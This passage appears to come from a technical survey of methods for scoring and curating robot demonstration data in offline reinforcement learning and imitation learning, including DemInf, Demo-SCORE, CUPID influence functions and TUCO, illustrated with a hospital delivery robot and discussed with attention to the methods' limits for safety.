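*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses another problem for algorithms that divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch. A transition's influence then depends on which other transitions are in the batch, which introduces bias and extra variance. The paper suggests this may explain why such algorithms do worse on logs that mix data from several tasks. It proposes sampling transitions in proportion to their weights and then treating them equally in the update, much as Hong and colleagues do with trajectories.

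Luck also distorts these weights. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) estimates an action's advantage as $V(s') - V(s)$, the change in value from one state to the next, and notes that this estimate is biased when outcomes depend partly on chance. If the robot takes a blind corner at full speed and the corridor happens to be empty, the action gets credit for the lucky outcome.

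Even accurate weights can't add actions that are missing from the dataset. In the full comparison by Park and colleagues, the method that moves the policy's action towards higher estimated values matched or outperformed advantage weighting in 15 of 16 settings.

### Using these scores for safety

Abolfazli and colleagues mention safe reinforcement learning as a use for DVORL, but they left testing whether it can identify safe transitions to future work. Their CLTV experiments three years later again measured only return. Haroon and Fleming did test a learned score on cost, but that score was learned from safety comparisons of short clips. DVORL and CLTV receive information about safety only if it is implicit in the target log.

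A hospital could use a target log of driving that a safety officer has approved. If DVORL's scoring worked, it would then favour old transitions that resemble the approved driving. However, ten thousand transitions at one per second cover less than three hours, and three hours of careful driving may include no emergency. A record of the old robot braking hard for a child would then be unlike anything in the target log and get a low score, although the new robot needs to learn from it. A near-collision would also get a low score, which suits a policy trained by behaviour cloning but not a method that needs examples of infeasible states to learn which states are feasible.

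Putting costs into CLTV's trajectory value would bring back the problem with negative returns in a worse form. If the hospital replaced the return with minus the cost, every trip without violations would score zero, the highest possible score, however closely it matched approved driving. Among trips with a cost of 10, one with a divergence of 0.1 would score about −9 and one with a divergence of 3 about −0.5, so CLTV would give higher scores to violations that looked less like the driving the safety officer had approved.

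## Scoring demonstrations by consistency and by likeness to success

Weighting trajectories by return doesn't help with demonstrations, because they usually all succeed. If a completed delivery earns 1 and the hospital throws away failed attempts, every demonstration has a return of 1 and gets the same weight. But some are much better to imitate than others. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The person succeeds, but a robot that copies the grip tends to drop the spoon.

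### Consistent actions and varied states

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define the quality of a set of demonstrations by how closely a policy trained on it keeps to the states the expert visits. If $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the shares of time that the policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi_E$ spend in each state, then over $T$ steps

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(T-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi^t}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot|s))\big].$$

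The right-hand side sums the differences between the policy's actions and the expert's, each weighted by the number of steps remaining. On a 120-second delivery, a difference in the first second counts 120 times as much as one in the last.

Consistent actions keep these differences small. If the technician sometimes passes a parked trolley on the left and sometimes on the right, the log contains two different actions for the same state, and a simple network may average them and steer into the trolley.

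Varied states also help, because the policy needs examples for the places it drifts into, but the source of the variety matters. Belkhale and colleagues added noise to scripted demonstrations in two simulated tasks, either to the environment or to the expert's actions, in amounts that spread the states equally. When there were few demonstrations, noise in the actions did much more harm than noise in the environment. If an outside disturbance pushes the robot off course, the recorded action is still the right response, whereas a noisy action is itself a bad example. The hospital would therefore do better to record a steady driver correcting the robot as someone nudges it than to record an unsteady driver.

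Too much variety spreads a small log thinly. Under simplifying assumptions, Belkhale and colleagues put the chance that the next state lies within $\epsilon$ of one of $N$ recorded next states at

$$1-\Big(1-\operatorname{erf}\big(\tfrac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\big)^d\Big)^N,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of state variables and erf is the error function. With ten variables, 100 samples and $\sigma = \epsilon$, the chance is about 14%. Doubling the noise reduces it to 0.03%, and making up for that would take about 560 times as much data.

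### What happens when operators differ in skill

Most tests of demonstration scores use RoboMimic, a collection of robot-arm recordings introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people controlled simulated arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The next table gives the percentage success rates on the Square task, in which the arm places a square nut on a rod. The second kind of cloning in the table uses a recurrent network, which also takes the preceding steps into account.

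| Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from experienced operators | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |
| Both of these | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 |
| All 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 |
| 200 from one proficient operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to those of the experienced ones lowered the performance of plain cloning by 12 points but raised that of the network with memory by 7. The same recordings can have a negative value for one network and a positive value for another. A likely reason is that when two operators handle the same situation differently, their actions seem inconsistent given only the current state, but the last few seconds of movement show which style the arm is following.

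BCQ did worse than cloning on all five logs, although it had done well on machine-generated data. CQL almost never succeeded at this task. Mandlekar and colleagues also recorded 100 successful placements of a can and 100 deliberate misses from the same starting positions. Although the misses can be identified from the rewards, BCQ succeeded in only 44.7% of attempts, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning.

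These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, which makes every method look better. They still seem repeatable. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) retrained the network with memory on Square and the can task and came within 7 points of the published rates.

Belkhale and colleagues measured consistency on the same recordings by grouping similar states and calculating how much the actions in each group varied. On Square, the inexperienced operators' actions varied no more than the experienced operators' (0.061 and 0.062), but cloning the inexperienced operators gave a success rate of 2%, compared with 36% for the experienced ones. The inexperienced operators gripped the nut in various places instead of by its handle, and Belkhale and colleagues suspect that comparing single actions misses such differences in strategy.

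### DemInf: how much the state reveals about the action

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose a score called DemInf that needs no rollouts. It estimates how much each demonstration adds to the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$,

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A|S).$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions over the whole log, and $H(A|S)$ is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Suppose half of the robot's deliveries go to a ward on the left and half to one on the right. A driver who always turns the correct way has $H(A) = 1$ bit and $H(A|S) = 0$, so the mutual information, $H(A) - H(A|S)$, is 1 bit. If the driver turns the wrong way one time in ten, it falls to 0.53 bits. It is zero for a driver who turns at random or who always turns left. Without the $H(A)$ term, the driver who always turns left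 would score as well as the one who is always correct, because both are perfectly predictable once the state is known, even though the first ignores the state.

$H(A|S)$ also rises when the driver can see something the robot can't. For example, if a technician looks round a corner and stops for a visitor, nothing in the robot's sensor data explains the stop.

Common neural estimators of mutual information need far more data than a few hundred demonstrations provide, so DemInf counts neighbours instead:

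1. Two networks compress the states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers each.
2. For each state–action pair, the algorithm finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their state distance and their action distance.
3. It counts the states ($n_s$) and the actions ($n_a$) that lie within that distance, and gives the pair the score $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to a logarithm.
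4. It limits extreme scores, averages the rest over each demonstration and discards the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

If drivers react to a situation in many different ways, the algorithm has to search further to find $k$ pairs that match in both state and action, so it counts more states as similar. Counting 60 similar states instead of 6, with the same number of similar actions, lowers the score by 2.2.

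Filtering individual steps by this score would remove essential ones. In the experienced operators' Square demonstrations, the score is lowest while the arm grasps the nut, because it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close.

On RoboMimic's can task with camera images, cloning only the demonstrations that DemInf kept worked better than cloning all of them, by more than 10%. On Square, DemInf was the only score tested whose selected demonstrations gave better results than the full set. Hejna and colleagues also recorded demonstrations of two tasks on a real arm, making deliberate mistakes in half of them. In both tasks, training on the half that DemInf selected worked better than training on a random half, but for putting a pen in a cup, training on the full set worked slightly better than either. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed more data, even poor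 data, to teach the network to interpret the images. Each of these real-world success rates comes from only 15 trials.

### Predictable mistakes

DemInf measures whether the state determines the action, not whether the action is right, so a driver who always turns the wrong way also has a mutual information of 1 bit. Hejna and colleagues state that the method assumes every demonstration completes the task. They also warn about pauses, because a robot that stands still is very easy to predict.

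Demonstrations that complete the task can still contain bad habits. If nine of the hospital's ten drivers cut the corner by the waiting room at speed and the tenth slows down, the tenth driver's actions are hard to predict from the rest of the log. Removing that driver's demonstrations would make the log more consistent but would also make the policy more dangerous. An emergency stop may also score poorly, because it has few close neighbours in the log and so is compared with many ordinary actions.

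*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven simpler scores on a systematic mistake. In 40% of the demonstrations, a simulated arm let go of its object on the way to the goal. A score for smooth movement ranked the faulty demonstrations above the clean ones about three times out of four. A score based on distance to the nearest neighbours, which included where the arm went, ranked them correctly 86% of the time. The policy succeeded 36% of the time when trained with the faulty demonstrations included and 63% when trained only on clean ones. Filtering by neighbour distance raised its success rate to 48%, recovering less than half of the loss. Another score detected the fault 76% of the time but left the policy at 37%. The results come from one simple simulator and three random seeds, and Bedi chose the fault partly because action statistics would miss it. DemInf was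 not among the seven scores. It might catch a mistake made by a minority, which makes actions less predictable, but not one that nearly everyone makes.

### Demo-SCORE: likeness to the robot's own successes

Chen and colleagues' method, Demo-SCORE, lets the robot try out what it has learned and uses the results to judge the demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save it at several points during training.
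2. Run each saved version and label every rollout a success ($y=1$) or a failure ($y=0$).
3. For each version except the last, train a small classifier $q$ to estimate from a single state whether it comes from a successful rollout. Its loss on a rollout of $T$ steps is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[y\log q(s_t)+(1-y)\log(1-q(s_t))\big].$$

4. Keep the classifier that does best on the rollouts of the last version.
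5. Score each demonstration by its average estimate, $\bar q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t q(s_t)$, and keep it if this exceeds the average over the rollouts on which the classifier trained.
6. Train a new policy on the demonstrations that remain.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of the nut task with mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations, all of them successful. Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%, and still reached 92.0% with 80 rollouts instead of 400. Adding the successful rollouts to the training data, a more obvious use of the same trials, reached 88.2%. Demo-SCORE's average fell to 88.5% when the classifier was not chosen on rollouts from a different version of the policy.

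On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, measured over 30 trials each. The method tended to discard demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. A person reviewing the recordings might not have marked either as a fault.

The classifier needs examples of both success and failure. If the first policy never succeeds, giving partial credit sometimes helps. On a long task with jellybeans that the first policy never completed, Chen and colleagues counted completed subtasks instead, and the new policy finished the whole task in 20% of trials. The rollouts must also resemble the demonstrations, because the classifier has no evidence about a demonstrated strategy that the policy has dropped.

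A classifier can also penalize demonstrations for features that accompany failure but don't cause it. Suppose the robot fails mostly in the east wing because a door there sticks. The classifier learns to associate east-wing states with failure, so Demo-SCORE discards the east-wing demonstrations, including those that show how to deal with the door. *CUPID* makes the general objection that likeness to successful rollouts doesn't establish which demonstrations caused the success. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) got comparable results without a classifier, by measuring how close each demonstration's states are to those of successful rollouts.

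### Likeness to a few chosen demonstrations

A newer approach needs no rollouts, only a handful of demonstrations that someone has chosen as good. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compare the gradient of each training example with the gradients of the chosen examples. Let $g(s,a)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi(a|s)$, scaled to length 1, and $V$ the set of chosen state–action pairs. The score is

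$$\max_{(s',a')\in V} g(s',a')^\top g(s,a),$$

averaged over each demonstration. Earlier methods such as Dass and colleagues' DataMIL use the loss on the whole of $V$. Lee and colleagues take the maximum because an example of reaching for an object may have nothing to do with an example of turning a screw.

This score depends on the action, unlike a comparison of states. If a policy predicts the action $\mu(s)$ with normally distributed error, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error, $a-\mu(s)$, times the derivative of the prediction. Two demonstrations of the same state therefore have gradients that point in opposite directions if one driver steers further left than the policy predicts and the other further right.

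On Mandlekar and colleagues' can-task recordings, which include deliberate misses, and on real arms, the method outperformed two others that retrieve similar-looking data, by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on the real robot. The comparison somewhat favoured the method, because Lee and colleagues kept as many demonstrations as there were successes, where they knew that number, and cut the reaching movement from the chosen can-task demonstrations because successes and misses share it. Anyone who already knows which recordings failed can also delete them directly. DemInf and Demo-SCORE were not among the main methods it was compared with.

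*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) uses prediction errors instead of gradients. Its method, PICKER, runs a pretrained policy on every demonstration and records the vector from the predicted action to the demonstrated one. On three benchmarks, it matched the success rates of methods that estimate each demonstration's effect on performance, but needed much less computation, about as much as retrieving similar data.

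### Do these scores beat using all the data?

In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 267 training runs on RoboMimic demonstrations selected by several published scores, though not by DemInf or Demo-SCORE. They compared the results with those from random selections of the same size and from the full set. No selection did significantly better than the full set, although the margins of error leave room for gains of several points. On Square, the shortest half of the demonstrations gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. A quarter selected for diverse movements gave only 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. The diverse quarter contained 51 demonstrations by the least skilled operators and two by the most skilled.

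One of the scores turned out to be little more than a stopwatch. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the total power of all the frequencies in the arm's recorded positions. Xu and colleagues show that this total equals

$$T^2 \times \text{the mean squared distance from the origin}.$$

Shuffling the positions in time would not change the score, so it can't distinguish smooth from jerky movement. On Square, its ranking of the demonstrations correlated at 0.999 with their length.

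This also weakens the part of the evidence for DemInf that rests on agreement with the operators' skill labels. Skilled operators are fast, and when Xu and colleagues kept the shortest quarter of the demonstrations, 60 of the 75 came from the most skilled group. Hejna and colleagues did not compare DemInf with selection by length.

How success is measured can reverse a result. Keeping the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations seemed to raise success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7% when Xu and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint over 50 rollouts. With the same training seeds but the final checkpoint and 200 rollouts, success fell from 80.5% to 79.5%.

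### From success labels to safety labels

These experiments also measure task success rather than safety. Demo-SCORE could in principle learn from safety labels instead, with $y=1$ for a rollout without violations. The classifier would then need examples of violations, and it would have few if violations were rare. If the first policy breaks the safety rule on one delivery in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that 100 trial deliveries contain no violation. Lee and colleagues' method doesn't need violations, because a safety officer can choose the good demonstrations. However, these may include no emergencies, as with an approved target log for DVORL.

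## Tracing a policy's successes and failures to demonstrations

Demo-SCORE keeps the demonstrations that resemble the robot's successful rollouts, but a demonstration can resemble a successful rollout without having caused it. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would show which ones its behaviour depends on, but that much retraining is impractical for the hospital. Influence functions estimate this dependence from a single trained policy, using derivatives instead of retraining.

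### Giving one example slightly more weight

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$ instead. The best parameters move to $\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient is again zero:

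$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how fast the parameters move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z;\theta) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. If $f$ is any measure of the trained model, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

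$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta).$$

Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted effect of deletion is $-1/n$ times the influence.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate this approximation is. Suppose four drivers pass a corner at 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0 metres per second, and the model predicts a single speed $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best prediction is the mean, 1.2. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the fast driver is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, so that driver's influence on the predicted speed is 0.8. Each driver has a weight of one quarter, so deleting the fast driver should change the prediction by about −0.2, to 1.0. The mean of the other three is actually 0.93. The estimated change is only three quarters of the real one because the approximation assumes that the deleted example has a small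 weight, and a quarter is too large. With thousands of examples, the error in this model would be negligible.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Large neural networks rarely meet these conditions. A network with a million parameters also has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

### From single actions to the outcome of a rollout

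*CUPID* applies the formula to cloned policies and takes the expected return $J$ as the measure $f$. The obstacle is the gradient $\nabla J$, because the return depends on how the world responds to the robot, and nobody has a formula for that. The way around it starts from the probability of a rollout $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

For any probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Therefore

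$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on $\theta$, so the unknown probabilities $P$ drop out. This step, the log-derivative trick, is also the basis of REINFORCE.

Substituting $\nabla J$ into the influence formula splits a demonstration's influence into many small comparisons. Each one compares a demonstrated step $(s,a)$ with a step $(s',a')$ that the robot took in a rollout:

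$$I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a'|s')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(s,a;\theta).$$

This action influence is positive if extra weight on the demonstrated step would make the robot's action more likely. On its own it does not show whether the action was any good. The return adds that information. For a demonstration $\xi$ of $T$ steps, the influence on expected return is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

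To estimate it, one runs the policy $m$ times, sets $R = 1$ for each success and $R = -1$ for each failure, and averages over the rollouts. A demonstration's score rises when it supports the robot's actions in successful rollouts and falls when it supports those in failed ones.

Take two rollouts of one step each, one a success and the other a failure, and two demonstrations, A and B.

| Demonstration | Influence on the successful action | Influence on the failed action | Score |
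|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2 |

B makes both actions more likely, but mainly the failed one, so its score is negative and the method drops it. If the log holds 100 demonstrations, dropping B should raise the expected return by 0.2/100 = 0.002. With returns of 1 and −1, this raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is far too little for the hospital to confirm by testing. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking demonstrations, either to delete those with the lowest scores or to add only the highest-scoring ones from a new batch. In both cases, the method adds up the scores of the chosen demonstrations, so it is a linear datamodel and has all the weaknesses of linear datamodels.

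### What the computed score leaves out

The *CUPID* experiments use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action over many small denoising steps. Such a policy has no simple formula for $\log\pi(a|s)$. *CUPID* first replaced it with the network's training loss, but the demonstrated steps that appeared most influential rarely resembled the rollout steps they were supposed to explain. It then switched to the squared size of the network's noise prediction, which had tracked the effects of deleting training examples better in earlier work on image generators.

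The researchers approximate the Hessian with TRAK, a published method for estimating influence in large networks. TRAK builds the approximation from the gradients themselves, which avoids computing second derivatives. It also multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to 4,000 numbers while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. TRAK normally averages its scores over several independently trained models, but the researchers use only one to save computation. Even so, scoring a whole set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy.

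The computed score thus relies on several approximations to the formula for $\Psi$. The researchers judge the score by the policies trained on the selected demonstrations, and do not compare it with the effect of deleting single demonstrations and retraining.

### Experiments in simulation and on a real arm

The researchers used three RoboMimic tasks with 300 human demonstrations each: lifting an object, placing a square nut, and Transport, a harder task that needs two arms. They scored the demonstrations using 100 rollouts and evaluated each new policy over 500 rollouts spread across its last ten checkpoints.

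DemInf, the score based on mutual information, kept more of the demonstrations that RoboMimic labels as high quality than CUPID did. But policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded at least as often, so the labels are an imperfect guide to what helps a policy. The best results came from a variant that averages CUPID's ranking with a consistency score, which ranks demonstrations lower if their influences are outliers. On Transport, this variant beat the published diffusion policy with less than 33% of the 300 demonstrations and less than a tenth of the parameters. The researchers found the smaller network separately, by shrinking the original until performance dropped.

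Results differed on the other two tasks, lifting and Square. On lifting, the policy trained on all the data never failed, and about 15% of the demonstrations were enough to reach the best performance. On Square, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance. Even selecting demonstrations by their true quality labels lowered success, so even the bad ones helped. The researchers suspect that curation helps most on complex tasks that require precision.

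They also designed three tasks for a real Franka arm, each with a different defect in the demonstrations. Here they used only 25 rollouts for scoring and 25 for testing.

In the first task, Figure-8, a robot arm ties a simplified sailor's hitch in a rope. The 160 demonstrations clearly differ in quality, falling into four tiers that range from steady work to hesitant attempts with retries. Curation with CUPID improved the success rate by 38% on average across its two uses, deleting old demonstrations and choosing new ones. Adding the consistency score improved it further.

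In Bookshelf, the demonstrations contain a misleading correlation. The arm has to take out a book, pulling it horizontally if it stands alone and vertically if another book lies on top. Of the 120 demonstrations, 60 show a lone book against a white background, 20 show a book with another on top against white, and 40 show a book with another on top against a dark background. The policy learned to associate white with pulling horizontally. In tests against a white background, it often ignored the book on top, which fell, and it succeeded in 44% of trials.

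After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, the success rate was 84%. It removed mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background, which had caused the failures. Demo-SCORE's classifier associated failure with the stacked book because the failed rollouts had it in common. Discarding demonstrations on that basis removes the ones that show how to deal with a stacked book, which is the same mistake as with the sticking door in the east wing.

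### Why consistency favoured the brittle strategy

The third task, TuckBox, is the closest of the three to a safety problem. The arm has to move a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slides the box, and in 40 it first picks the box up and puts it down in front of the shelf. Every demonstration succeeds. Before testing, the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the box. This change makes sliding unreliable, and the camera can't detect it. The policy trained on all the data always slid the box and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the policy succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, about as often as when the researchers selected the pick-and-place demonstrations by hand.

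DemInf and the variant with the consistency score did not fix the problem. Sliding is one smooth movement that hardly varies between demonstrations, while picking up and placing has several stages and varies more. It also requires a grasp, where DemInf's scores are lowest. Both methods therefore scored the pick-and-place demonstrations low and deleted from both groups more evenly, so sliding remained the usual strategy. A better measure of consistency would not have helped, because the demonstrations were recorded before the box's weight changed. Only rollouts with the altered box could show that sliding now fails.

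CUPID worked here without any successes, whereas Demo-SCORE requires both successes and failures. If the table above included only the failed rollout, A would score −0.1 and B −0.5, so B would still be the one to drop.

Strictly, however, the theory gives no ranking in this case. If a policy fails every time, the return is always −1, a tiny change in weights does not alter it, and the exact influence of every demonstration is zero. The useful ranking must come from the approximations, which in effect measure how strongly each demonstration supports the failures that the robot happened to produce. This is a sensible measure, but it identifies demonstrations that did not contribute to those failures, which may not be demonstrations that work. If the log had contained a third strategy that the policy never tried and that also failed with the new weight, CUPID would probably have ranked it as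 highly as picking the box up.

Even a large model pretrained on varied data can learn a brittle strategy from bad demonstrations. The researchers took $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model pretrained on a large and varied collection of robot data, and trained it further on Figure-8 and TuckBox. With all the demonstrations, it could not complete either task reliably. With only the demonstrations that CUPID had selected using the small diffusion policies, it did much better, performing roughly as well as the small policies or slightly worse. This suggests that selecting data with a small model and then training the large one on it could save computation. The approach should work when the fault lies in the demonstrated behaviour itself, as it did here, but the same demonstration can affect two models differently.

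### How many rollouts, and how many demonstrations to keep

REINFORCE is known for noisy estimates, and CUPID's estimates are noisy for the same reason. They can be less precise than those REINFORCE needs in training, because CUPID only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. When the researchers varied the number of rollouts, CUPID's selections stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on lifting and Square, but took between 50 and 100 on Transport. Among the simulated tasks, curation also helped most on Transport, so the tasks that benefit most from curation may need the most rollouts.

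The user chooses in advance how many demonstrations to delete, and a bad choice can undo the benefit. The estimated effect of deletion is least reliable when many demonstrations are removed, because it comes from a derivative at the full log and ignores interactions between demonstrations. For example, ten near-copies of an excellent delivery all get similar high scores, so the method keeps them all, although one or two might be enough. It may also delete every near-copy of a mediocre delivery, even if no other demonstration shows how to use the goods lift.

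### The closest match instead of the sum

Lee and colleagues' method also compares gradients, but uses only the closest match among a few chosen demonstrations. They point out that when all the rollouts are successes, CUPID's score sums a training step's influence over every step of every rollout, including irrelevant ones. If a training step has a similarity of 0.9 with one relevant validation step and −0.1 with each of nine irrelevant ones, the sum is 0 but the maximum is 0.9. On a banana-grasping task with a real robot arm, taking the maximum gave better selections and better policies than averaging.

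Scoring a training step by its maximum similarity to any approved action can hide harm to safety. A step with a similarity of 0.5 to one approved action and −0.9 to another scores 0.5, even though it pushes the policy strongly away from the second action, which could be an emergency stop.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on the can recordings with deliberate misses and on 100 attempts to grasp the banana, of which 40 failed. For each case, the next table compares it with the best of the methods that retrieve similar-looking data.

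| Task | Steps from successful trajectories, Lee | Same, best alternative | Policy success, Lee | Same, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, simulated | 99.4% | 67.8% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Banana, real arm | 83.6% | 67.3% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

In another experiment, the arm had to pick up and place a banana after training on 80 successful demonstrations with other objects. The policy trained on the higher-scoring half of the demonstrations succeeded in 93.3% of trials. A policy trained on demonstrations selected for similar states and actions succeeded in only 20%, a lower rate than with all the data.

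Selecting single steps instead of whole trajectories lowered the success rate on the banana task. The highest-scoring steps were mostly grasps, so the selection left out much of the reaching that has to come before them. This agrees with what Haroon and Fleming found when they weighted single transitions for safety.

The method also works without chosen demonstrations. On a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran the existing policy 20 times, and it succeeded 5 times and failed 15 times. They scored each training demonstration against the successes, subtracted its score against the failures, and kept the best 100 of 150. A new policy trained on those 100 did better than the old one. This procedure is similar to CUPID with returns of 1 and −1, except that it uses the maximum instead of the sum.

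### Choosing demonstrations that complement each other

*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of near-copies. It considers a robot with a handful of real demonstrations and many simulated ones. Some of the simulated demonstrations help on the real robot, while others teach habits that work only in the simulator. Like CUPID, the method computes each demonstration's influence on each rollout, but it keeps the separate numbers as a profile instead of adding them up right away.

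Suppose three rollouts succeed. Demonstrations D and E each have the profile (0.6, 0, 0), so they support only the first rollout, while F has the profile (0, 0.6, 0) and supports only the second. All three profiles total 0.6, so CUPID ranks them equally. TUCO first removes the part of each profile that reflects the total, which for three successes means subtracting the profile's average from each entry. This leaves (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) for D and E and (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2) for F. Once D is selected, E adds no new direction, but F does.

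To measure this, the method scales each remainder to a vector $v_i$ of length 1 and calculates the coverage of a selection $S$ as

$$G(S) = \log\det\Big(\mathbf{1} + \rho\sum_{i\in S} w_i\, v_i v_i^\top\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix, $w_i$ is larger for demonstrations with a higher total, and $\rho$ sets the scale. The determinant grows with the volume that the vectors span, so a near-copy adds little. The method starts with an empty selection and repeatedly adds the demonstration with the best combination of total influence and extra coverage. It considers only demonstrations whose total is positive and makes up at least a small part of their profile, since otherwise it would favour those that are unusual without being useful.

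Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with three tasks: inserting a peg, stacking a cube, and one called CupCake. They used ten recorded successes per task both as the real training data and as the rollouts for scoring. They then used each method to select 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent over 40 trials per task.

| Training data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
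|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real demonstrations | 15.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| … plus all 1,200 simulated | 17.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| … plus a random 600 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| … plus 600 chosen by a simplified DataMIL | 22.5 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 62.5 |
| … plus 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| … plus 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring by influence. CUPID raises the average from 25.8% to 73.3%, and the coverage term adds another 12.5 points. The last two rows differ by three, four and eight trials out of 40, so only the CupCake difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. Selecting for variety alone matched TUCO on StackCube and CupCake but reached only 10% on the peg task.

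Experiments that transfer from one simulator to another better show what coverage contributes, because they include several random seeds and budgets. In them, TUCO beat ranking by total influence by 2.1 points on average and by 3.0 points with budgets of at most a quarter of the data, so coverage matters more when there is less room for duplicates.

On Square, with demonstrations and tests in the same simulator, Zhu and colleagues got better results by training on half of the demonstrations than on all of them. With half of the data, TUCO scored 14.2 points higher than CUPID. The earlier finding that removing almost any demonstration hurts performance on this task may therefore be partly due to CUPID's selection method.

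All ten scoring rollouts on the real robot succeeded, so the scores contain no information about what causes failure. As in TuckBox, where every rollout failed, the method doesn't estimate the exact influence on return. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the total as support for the successes they observed. Under new conditions, with a coloured light strip around the peg and the hole, the success rate of TUCO's policy fell from 82.5% to 25%. CUPID's fell to 15%, and the policy trained on all the simulated data failed in all 20 trials.

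### When the policy gathers its own data

When the log is fixed, a demonstration's contribution has a clear meaning, because deleting the demonstration leaves every other record the same. When a policy gathers its own data, an early record also affects which records come later. Suppose that a near-collision at the swing door teaches the robot to approach the door slowly, and that the robot keeps learning from its own trips all week. If we delete the near-collision and retrain on the rest of the week as recorded, the deletion seems to make little difference, because the later trips all show slow approaches. But if the robot had never learned from the near-collision, it would have kept approaching fast, and the rest of the log would be different.

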